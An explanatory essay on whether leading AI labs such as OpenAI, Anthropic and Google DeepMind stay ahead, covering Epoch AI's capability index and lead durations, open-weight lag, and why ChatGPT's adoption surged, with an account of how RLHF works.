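# Whether leading AI labs stay ahead, and why AI products are sometimes adopted suddenly

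## What it means for an AI lab to be ahead

Artificial intelligence (AI) labs are companies and research groups that build AI models and the products that run on them. OpenAI brought this work to the public in November 2022 with ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. Its closest rivals in 2026 are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Industry observers usually regard one lab as "ahead", but they often change their minds about which one. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, an article from spring 2026, describes how OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025. In its account, Google then took the lead, Anthropic was ahead by spring, and OpenAI was already catching up again.

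That is a lot of movement for an industry whose leading companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power. This is partly because "ahead" has several meanings, and a lab can be ahead in one sense and behind in another.

### How a lab makes a chatbot

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. The function has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the lab sets in a first round of training on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program then shifts the parameters slightly so that the correct word would have had a higher probability. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares this to a guessing game in which a better model is surprised less often. Engineers measure the surprise as a "loss", the average of −log *p*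 over all the words, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Parekh reports that, on OpenAI's own data, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model in November 2026.

After this first training, a model can continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant. If a user types a question, it may well reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So the lab trains it again, on far less material, to shape how it behaves. This stage is called post-training. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, and the lab trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. In another, the model works through mathematics or programming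 problems at length, and the lab rewards it when a computer confirms that the result is right.

The lab builds a product around the finished model, with features such as a chat window, a memory of past conversations, and access to files and the web. These features are ordinary software, but they matter more than one might expect. Fortune (2025) quotes the research scientist Ariel Herbert-Voss, who regarded ChatGPT's chat box as game-changing in itself. In the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concedes that the product had since become confusing, with a menu of models under names like "o3-mini-high" that meant little to most customers. Some products go well beyond chat. An agent, for example, is a model in a program that lets it take many steps and use tools until it finishes a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for writing software.

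A frontier lab is a company that trains its own AI models, at or near the best capability of the day. Most companies that sell AI products instead pay to use someone else's model, as Amazon did when it chose Claude for its new Alexa. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists five American frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. These are the developers with the most computing power. In principle, Epoch AI would also count labs with less computing power whose models can compete worldwide, such as the leading Chinese labs.

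### Four kinds of lead

An AI lab is ahead when it is first on a stated measure by a stated margin. The usual measures are capability, users, revenue and computing power ("compute"), and in late 2026 no lab was first on all four.

The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both scored about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many standard tests into a single scale. OpenAI had more users, with 1.2 billion active on ChatGPT according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was higher, with a run-rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to the company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's run-rate was $50 billion by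 its own accounting, or $70 billion by Anthropic's method, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind in compute at the end of 2025, with Anthropic third, but the ranges for the top two overlap so much that either could have been first.

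Most people who use AI pay nothing for it, so a lab with a small number of heavy, paying customers can earn more than one with a much larger free audience.

Even one of these leads may not hold for every kind of task. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-6 Astra topped the ECI, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found it three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software part of the index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) made GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. The lab in first place overall may therefore be the wrong choice for a customer who wants software written.

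Being ahead in compute can mean owning more or using more. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Google rents much of that out or needs it for other things. Google DeepMind probably gets slightly under half of Google's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. So Google is far ahead in the compute it owns, but its lab uses about as much as OpenAI.

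### Capability, usefulness and adoption

Capability is what a model can do when tested, regardless of who uses it or its price. Usefulness is what a product is worth to a particular user for their own tasks, after accounting for price and effort. Adoption is how many people or firms use the product, regardless of how much they use it or whether they keep using it.

How much a more capable model helps depends on the task. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most work, although Claude Fable 5.2 is its most capable generally available model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better for most everyday purposes, and he prefers Opus 5.5 for editing. On very long or difficult tasks, Fable 5.2 is better and can do things that were previously out of reach. Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks cannot justify its price.

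Test scores mislead about usefulness for other reasons too. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that labs sometimes train their models for the test. To get closer to real work, they gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That is still a fail, because a person has to find and fix the remaining faults. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that their successors also failed.

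The exception was making basic charts, which Fable 5.1 could do acceptably at the first attempt most of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it in its daily work. I think this small case is a good model of the larger ones. The charts may have improved gradually over many releases, but Epoch AI began to automate the work only when their quality passed a certain point.

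Adoption can also lag behind usefulness. People have to hear of a product, try it and fit it into their routines, and firms have to approve it and pay for it. An older essay, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, calls the link between capability and AI's effect on society "extremely weak" and identifies product development and the rate of adoption as the bottleneck.

### The argument that a lead can be overturned

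Anyone who expects leaders to fall suddenly is relying on four premises:

1. The usefulness of an AI product can rise sharply in a single release.
2. When it does, many people take up the product, or switch to it, within weeks.
3. The lab that makes the release need not be the current leader.
4. The old leader cannot match the release before users have settled on the new product.

If all four hold, a lab can fall behind in users or revenue with little warning, even if it was well ahead a few months before.

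Coding agents are the standard recent example of a sharp rise in usefulness. Willison (2026) dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made their agents reliable enough for software engineers to use every day. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) also suggests that coding agents may have reached a critical threshold at about that time, and compares it with the launch of ChatGPT. Parekh notes that as OpenAI's loss fell from model to model, nobody knew in advance when new abilities would appear. In Willison's account, however, two rival labs reached the threshold together, and a jump that labs make at the same time need not change which one is ahead.

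Rapid adoption can come from people who had no AI product before or from existing users switching products. New demand alone can change which lab is ahead. ChatGPT grew from nearly 1 billion weekly users in July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*) to 1.2 billion by November, in the same year that Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT departments avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch.

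Anthropic is also the main evidence for the claim that a challenger can make the decisive release. At the end of 2025 it used less compute than OpenAI and accounted for only $9 billion of the two companies' combined $30 billion revenue run-rate. A lab's reputation can change even faster than its revenue. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, the commentator Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-5*, suggested that one better model from a rival could quickly persuade people that Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI had taken the lead.

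The last premise is about whether users settle before the old leader can produce something as good. Users settle by building up switching costs, which are the money, time or stored data they would lose by moving again. According to Axios, OpenAI's Codex had rapidly closed the gap with Claude Code by spring 2026, so catching up can be quick. The premise is also in tension with the one about rapid adoption, because customers who can leave the old leader within weeks can presumably leave the new one just as fast. The argument works best where new users had no settled habits before and acquire them afterwards, or where the new product is harder to leave than the old one was.

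### The argument that the leader keeps its place

The opposing argument is that a few advantages accumulate over years and outlast any one release, even though labs trade places on tests from month to month.

Compute comes first because a lab needs it both to develop its next model and to serve customers of its current one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. A small lab with a sudden success may therefore have to choose between turning customers away and cutting back its research, while a larger lab can serve its users and still run many experiments to look for what the rival found. You and Bye describe a loop that reinforces a lead: better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which makes better AI.

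The loop needs money up front, since labs commit to compute years before they know what they will earn. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing capacity. A company with large profits from another business, such as Google, can keep paying such bills through a bad year. Axios writes of Google's "cash moat", but the same article cites a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute contracts if revenue did not accelerate. A rival with a better product but less money might have to slow down when it should be expanding. Still, the loop does not always favour the incumbent. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

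Habit may keep users with a product they already know. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that a team at Google Docs gave "users hate change" as its reason for rarely changing the product. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when OpenAI switched its underlying model, and the switch alone caused a furor. People who object that strongly to a new model inside a familiar product may be slow to move to an unfamiliar product, particularly if the old one holds their past conversations and does most of what they want. A rival would then have to be much better for long enough that ordinary users noticed.

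Distribution, the channels through which a product reaches people, can save a company from having to win users one at a time. Google can put an AI assistant into a search engine, a phone system and office software that people already open every day. Its search engine handles about five queries for every search-like query that ChatGPT handles, according to a count by OpenAI, which has not explained its method. A company with that reach can release a product late that is only as good as the leader's and still reach a huge audience. Cloud companies play a similar role in the business market, because a firm can buy a model through the supplier it already uses. However, more than one lab can sell through the same cloud company. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, now sells access to OpenAI's models as well.

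## How long leads in capability have lasted

Leads in capability have the best public record of the four kinds, because outsiders can test a model as soon as they get access to it. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, goes back to early 2023. Over that period the best model changed every couple of months, but the leading lab changed only about half as often.

### How the ECI joins many tests into one scale

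AI researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. No single benchmark can measure progress for long. Early models get nearly everything wrong, and a few years later the best models all score close to 100%, so the test no longer separates them. Labs and testers also rarely run every model on every benchmark. A 2023 model and a 2026 model are therefore hard to compare directly, because their scores often come from different tests.

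Schools met this problem long ago, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the ECI borrows their solution, item response theory. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which is how sharply scores on it rise as models improve. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73%, and each further ten points should raise the score to 88%, 95% and then 98%. The gains shrink near the top, so a nearly solved benchmark adds little information about the best models. Epoch AI also publishes the curve for each benchmark. Some curves are steep, and models will saturate those benchmarks quickly, while benchmarks with shallower curves can separate models over a wider range.

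Neither the models' capabilities nor the benchmarks' difficulties are known beforehand, so Epoch AI's software searches for the values that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. This relies on different models having taken some of the same benchmarks. If one model has taken benchmarks A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B show how far apart the two models are. That makes it possible to work out how much harder C is than A, even though neither model took both. Epoch AI's *Overview* calls this stitching the benchmarks together. A model gets a high capability score by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it.

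The formula depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. A score of 174 therefore doesn't mean that a model is "16% more capable" than GPT-5.

A gap in points means more as a gap in time. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate one point is worth 26 days and seven points are worth half a year. The exchange rate was very different before then. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fifteen months later, the top score rose by only four points, so seven points would have been about two years of progress. (The pace picked up with the first reasoning models, which labs train to work through a problem at length before answering.)

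The conversion gives the average time the whole field would need to gain a given number of points, but a particular rival may need much less. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it scored five points above the best model from any other lab, a lead of more than four months at the field's average rate of progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was within a third of a point of it 47 days later. The gap between published scores doesn't account for any model a rival may already be training when the leader releases its own.

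### The record since GPT-4

In July 2026, Epoch AI published figures on how long each model had stayed at the top of the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on March 14, 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, 98 days from December 2024, followed by o1-mini with 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84. The 17 models that led after GPT-4, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks.

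GPT-4's year-long lead is the longest in the public index, which has no scores for models from before 2023. Epoch AI's provisional estimates suggest that no earlier model led for as long, but these estimates are very uncertain.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported the finding as the lead having "changed hands 17 times". That is true of models, but a lab that replaces its own best model has not lost its lead, and OpenAI did this repeatedly. Epoch AI's table of scores and release dates allows a recount by lab:

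| Lab in first place | Its leading models | Lead ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | February 29, 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | April 9, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | June 20, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | September 12, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | March 25, 2025 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 216 |
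| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | still first in mid-June 2026 | 187 or more |

By this count, the leading lab changed eight times in a little over three years. OpenAI led on about 86% of days, Anthropic on 10% and Google DeepMind on 4%. Even without GPT-4's long run, OpenAI's share is 80%.

The median lead of seven weeks partly reflects how often OpenAI releases models. GPT-5's lead, for example, ended after 61 days because OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point higher and gave customers no reason to change supplier.

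In the recount, challengers overturned OpenAI's lead four times in this period, but OpenAI regained first place each time, after between 22 and 84 days. A challenger trying to turn a lead in capability into a lasting lead in users therefore seems to have had about three to twelve weeks to do it.

These dates do not match the changes in the lead that Axios described. On the ECI, Google DeepMind's lead in late 2025 lasted 23 days, and Anthropic was never first in the spring of 2026. Observers were presumably judging by other things, such as how well coding agents worked or how fast revenue was growing.

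### From June to November 2026

It then became harder to tell which model led. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Epoch AI at first gave it 161 points and GPT-5.5 Pro 160. The news site ProPakistani reported that this was Anthropic's first time in the lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the table Epoch AI published with its July count, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again, by 161.29 to 161.00. Neither model had changed, but Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds tests and models, which shifts old scores slightly each time.

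By September OpenAI had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 162. A Chinese news report by 李 (2026), *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, says that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 2 and that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra about a day later. Lee gives their scores as 164 and 166, so Anthropic's lead lasted about a day if it ended with the announcement. It lasted longer if measured by wider availability, because OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Astra only to selected organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The Chinese report also quotes a user of the social network X who thought that OpenAI had finally passed the Fable models after trailing them for a long time, although OpenAI had already been a point ahead of Fable 5 on the ECI before September.

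GPT-6 Astra held the record for about two months. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in November with a score of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly matched it. Because of the refitting, the 174 is not strictly comparable with September's 166. The leading lab had changed at least three more times since June, counting Fable 5.1's single day in the lead, and no lab was clearly ahead as the year was ending.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

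Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They limit the value of a lead because customers can switch to them and not depend on any frontier lab. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026.

To get this figure, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available on each day, then looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Each day's lag is the time elapsed since that date. Epoch AI tested significance with a bootstrap. It repeatedly drew a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refitted the whole index to see which of the two models came out ahead. If the open-weight model did so in at least 5% of the draws, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up.

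Four months is the shortest of several fair estimates of the lag, because the test behind it gives the open-weight model the benefit of the doubt. The noisier the data, the shorter the measured lag. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher than its rival's, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover.

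The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Closed labs also do not always release their best models. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap appears to have widened a little.

The lag of Chinese models is nearly the same measure as the lag of open-weight models, because the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's table all come from Chinese labs. The main exception is Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, which was the best Chinese model in the table. Alibaba sells access to it without publishing the parameters. It scored 153.2, and Gemini 3 Pro had taken first place six months earlier with 153.4, so the Chinese frontier was about six months behind on best-estimate scores. Qwen3.7-Max was also eight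 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap of seven months at the usual rate of improvement.

How far Chinese models lag also depends on when one looks. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 still scored below the level that OpenAI's o3 had set seven and a half months earlier. But when DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, the first American model to exceed its score was only five weeks old. R1 was still three points below o1, a gap equal to more than two months of average progress. Scores at the frontier rise in steps, so a model released soon after a large step can trail by many points even if it is only a few weeks behind.

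### Whether the ECI can tell who is first

Epoch AI ranks models by its best estimate of their scores and counts a model as the new leader if it beats the previous best by any amount. Most of the increases were small. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year-long lead by scoring one point higher, and only o1-mini and o1 beat the previous best by more than four points.

The uncertainty is much larger than that. In the July table, GPT-5.5 Pro's interval runs from 158 to 170, and Fable 5's from 158 to 169. These wide intervals make the ranking look less reliable than it is, because much of the error is shared. If Epoch AI has misjudged the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took, both scores move in the same direction and their order may not change. The bootstrap allows for this by comparing the two models within each draw. Still, no method could reliably separate two models 0.3 points apart.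 Epoch AI expects several leads would lengthen moderately if only statistically significant changes counted.

Refitting the scores can add or remove a lab's turn in first place. An older version, which Epoch AI used for its open-weight estimate, has Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 in February 2026, ahead of everything OpenAI had released, and this put Google DeepMind in the lead for two weeks. The July version has it at 155.1, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. Counting the changes of lead to and from Google DeepMind, and another for Fable 5's brief lead in June, would raise the total from eight to eleven. The exact count is less reliable than the broad pattern, which is that OpenAI led most of the time and its rivals were seldom far behind.

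The ECI also misses leads held by unreleased models, because it dates a lead from the day a model comes out. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first on Anthropic's own version of the index, with 159.2. The best public model at the start of that month, GPT-5.4 Pro, has 157.9 on the ordinary ECI. These scores don't establish that Anthropic was ahead. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains that they are not directly comparable, because Anthropic built its version mostly from its own private benchmarks, which overlap little with the public data. A public ranking shows only who has released the best model, and another lab may well have a better unreleased one for months at a time.

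Finally, a single capability score averages over strengths that differ by field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a way to measure them separately. The method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then recalculates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. With this method, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 164 on software, behind Fable 5.1, even though Astra had set a record of 170 in mathematics.

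Choosing different tests can reverse even the overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes its own index, and GPT-6 Astra scored five points below Fable 5.1 on it. The company found GPT-6 Astra ahead on several individual tests, including Terminal-Bench, and much less likely to make things up than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol was still the best of all models at presenting long pieces of office work. When two careful indexes rank different models first, the gap is probably too small to matter to most users, who would do better to look at results for their own kind of work.

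### Turnover within a group of three

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have led the ECI since March 2023. Other labs have come close. In February 2026 xAI's Grok 4.20 was less than two points below the leader, and in April Meta's Muse Spark was a little over three points below. No Chinese model has led the index in that period.

Whether this counts as turnover or persistence depends on the reader's purpose. A firm choosing a model would see turnover, since the best model in January will probably not be the best in April. An investor choosing among the three labs would see OpenAI usually ahead for a long stretch, then nearly even with Anthropic by the end of 2026. The same three labs keep returning to the top, so a government deciding which companies to regulate, or a fourth lab hoping to join them, would see persistence.

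Time in first place can also exaggerate how dominant a lab was. A stricter standard would count a lead only when a model is at least seven points, or half a year of progress, ahead of every other lab's best model. After GPT-4, o1 is the only model in the July table that meets this standard, and it did so for about five weeks, so for most of the period no lab led. On most of the days that make up OpenAI's 86%, a competitor's model was only a few points behind, close enough that price, habit or a better product could decide which one people used.

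## Why ChatGPT spread when the models behind it had not

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free preview to collect feedback from users. It had been selling access to similar models for most of that year, and to their predecessor GPT-3 since 2020, but few people outside the software industry had used them directly. Two months later ChatGPT had tens of millions of users. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it and found them still puzzled by its popularity. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, said "honestly, we don't understand."

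ChatGPT's launch was a kind of natural experiment, because the number of users rose enormously while the underlying model hardly changed. A better model therefore can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI changed several other things at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. But most of them had existed separately before, so we can check whether any had caused a surge by itself.

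### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI opened it to a private group of testers in mid-2020, according to *GPT-3 for All*. The testers used it through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI charged by the amount of text.

| Date | Release | Who could use it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | GPT-3 | Selected developers | A much larger model |
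| January 2021 | First InstructGPT models | API customers, as a beta | Training on example answers |
| November 18, 2021 | GPT-3 without a waiting list | Any developer in a supported country | Access only |
| January 27, 2022 | InstructGPT as the API's default | API customers | Training on answers that people rated highly |
| By March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | API customers | A stronger base model, GPT-3.5 |
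| November 28, 2022 | text-davinci-003 | API customers | Full RLHF on GPT-3.5 |
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone who signed up in a supported country, free | Training on dialogue, and a chat page |

These models were in use well before ChatGPT. VentureBeat reports that by March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps. OpenAI dropped the waiting list that November, so developers could sign up and start the same day (OpenAI, 2021). They didn't need to write code, because OpenAI's website had a page called the Playground where they could type text and the model would continue it.

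GPT-3 was awkward to use, however, because it had no post-training. Users had to write an opening whose most likely continuation was what they wanted. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives Leike's example of asking the model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though it were filling in a random web page. InstructGPT, a version with further training, produced a sentence about people going to the Moon and sending back pictures. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT, after more than a year of beta testing, would be the API's default.

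The next model, text-davinci-002, was built on a new base model, GPT-3.5, though OpenAI didn't reveal that name until later. One developer who used the API most days noticed the big improvement in quality with this model and found the benefits of text-davinci-003 less clear.

Others were more impressed by text-davinci-003, which came out two days before ChatGPT, according to Why Try AI. Scale AI's side-by-side comparison, *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, found that the new model gave longer answers and could write rhyming poems, which its predecessor mostly could not. *OpenAI upgrades GPT-3, stunning with rhyming poetry and lyrics* (l33tdawg, 2022) describes how a short rhyming poem about relativity amazed programmers on the forum Hacker News. Leike was more restrained, saying in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* that the new model got higher ratings from people "without being fundamentally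 more capable".

The price did not change. xguru (2022) gives it as two cents per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A thousand tokens make about 750 English words, so a 300-word answer cost less than a cent.

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but changed the data. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. The launch announcement compares the two models on a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if this had happened and wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then described how the visit might go.

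John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the models did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks. He thought ChatGPT was more accessible and better at working out what users meant, and that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it.

### How RLHF works

The fullest account of the method is the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, to supply the human judgement. The training had three steps:

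1. Labelers wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those answers word by word. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
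3. The language model then answered about 31,000 prompts with no person involved. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. Suppose it gives the answer that the labeler preferred a score of *r*₁ and the other a score of *r*₂. Its predicted probability that the labeler would choose the first is

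1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

which is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses for benchmark scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Training minimises the average of −log of this probability, so the reward model has to change most where it was confidently wrong. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, which is why the researchers asked for rankings and not a single choice between two answers.

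A language model trained only to raise its score from the reward model might start producing strange text that the reward model scored highly. To prevent this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's word probabilities moved away from those it had after supervised fine-tuning. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training data, because RLHF had made the model worse on a few public benchmarks.

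The whole procedure needed less than 2% of the computing and data used in GPT-3's initial training. OpenAI therefore thought of it as "unlocking" abilities GPT-3 already had but users struggled to reach through prompts. If that's right, a product can become much more useful even if its model learns little that is new.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

The labelers directly compared answers from the tuned and untuned models. They preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. With both models at full size, Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples in the prompt. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the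 answer should contain only information from the supplied text.

A second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, had about the same preferences as the first. This suggests that the first group wasn't simply rewarding a model it had trained to its own tastes. Most test prompts came from people already using an early InstructGPT, so their style may have suited it, but the result hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

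The small model was better than GPT-3 at giving people the sort of answer they had asked for, which made it more useful but doesn't mean that it knew more. The researchers also tried tuning GPT-3 on large collections of standard academic tasks, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to those versions nearly four times out of five. Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly because academic tasks are chosen to be easy to grade, like classification and question answering. Those two uses made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

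This was a large gain in usefulness on prompts from real customers. OpenAI was selling the improved models in early 2022, but there was no rush of new users.

### How many people came

OpenAI's staff underestimated the demand for ChatGPT. A press account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president then announced that it had passed a million users within five days. Fortune notes that Facebook took ten months to reach a million. The ChatGPT figure is the company's own count and presumably includes people who tried it once and never came back.

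The best-known figure is the 100 million monthly users that ChatGPT supposedly had by January 2023. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) attributes it to analysts at the bank UBS, who used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives the underlying number as 123 million unique visitors in January, up 116% from the month before. That implies about 57 million in December, ChatGPT's first full month.

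The New York Times reported a much lower figure. Two people with knowledge of the numbers told the paper that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusts this more than the UBS figure, because Similarweb bases its estimates on information from some browser extensions. The gap is even wider for traffic than for users. *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, which Carr wrote for Similarweb, puts traffic at about five times the newspaper's figure. Similarweb cautions that its data include estimates and extrapolations.

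Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Someone with a phone and a laptop can count as two visitors, and someone who saw a notice that the service was overloaded was a visitor but perhaps not a user. Timing could matter too. By Carr's figures, traffic was growing by 3.4% a day, which doubles it in three weeks, so a count from early January would have been badly out of date by the end of the month. But a fivefold difference would take about seven weeks of such growth, so I doubt that timing explains all of it.

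The Pew Research Center found that 14% of American adults, or around 36 million people, had tried ChatGPT by March 2023. A worldwide total of 100 million by then is believable, though the survey doesn't show what the total was in January. Even the lower estimate of 30 million would be unusually fast growth. Picciano's *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* repeats the newspaper's comparison with Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million users. By either estimate, people had taken up ChatGPT on a scale that they had not with text-davinci-002.

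### What had failed to cause a surge before

GPT-3.5, the stronger base model, had been on sale for about eight months without reaching a mass audience. A good model was probably still necessary, though. Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's makers, told Heaven that there had been so many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot that "the odds were stacked against us". Those earlier chatbots mostly ran on much weaker models.

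It is harder to judge whether RLHF was a sufficient cause. Customers had been using InstructGPT by default for ten months before ChatGPT, but the fact that it did not spread does not rule RLHF out, because the versions on the API were not trained quite as the paper describes. Up to and including text-davinci-002, OpenAI had people rate the model's answers and then trained it to imitate the best ones, without using a reward model. The first GPT-3.5 model with full RLHF, text-davinci-003, came out two days before ChatGPT, which was far too short a time to learn whether it would have spread on its own.

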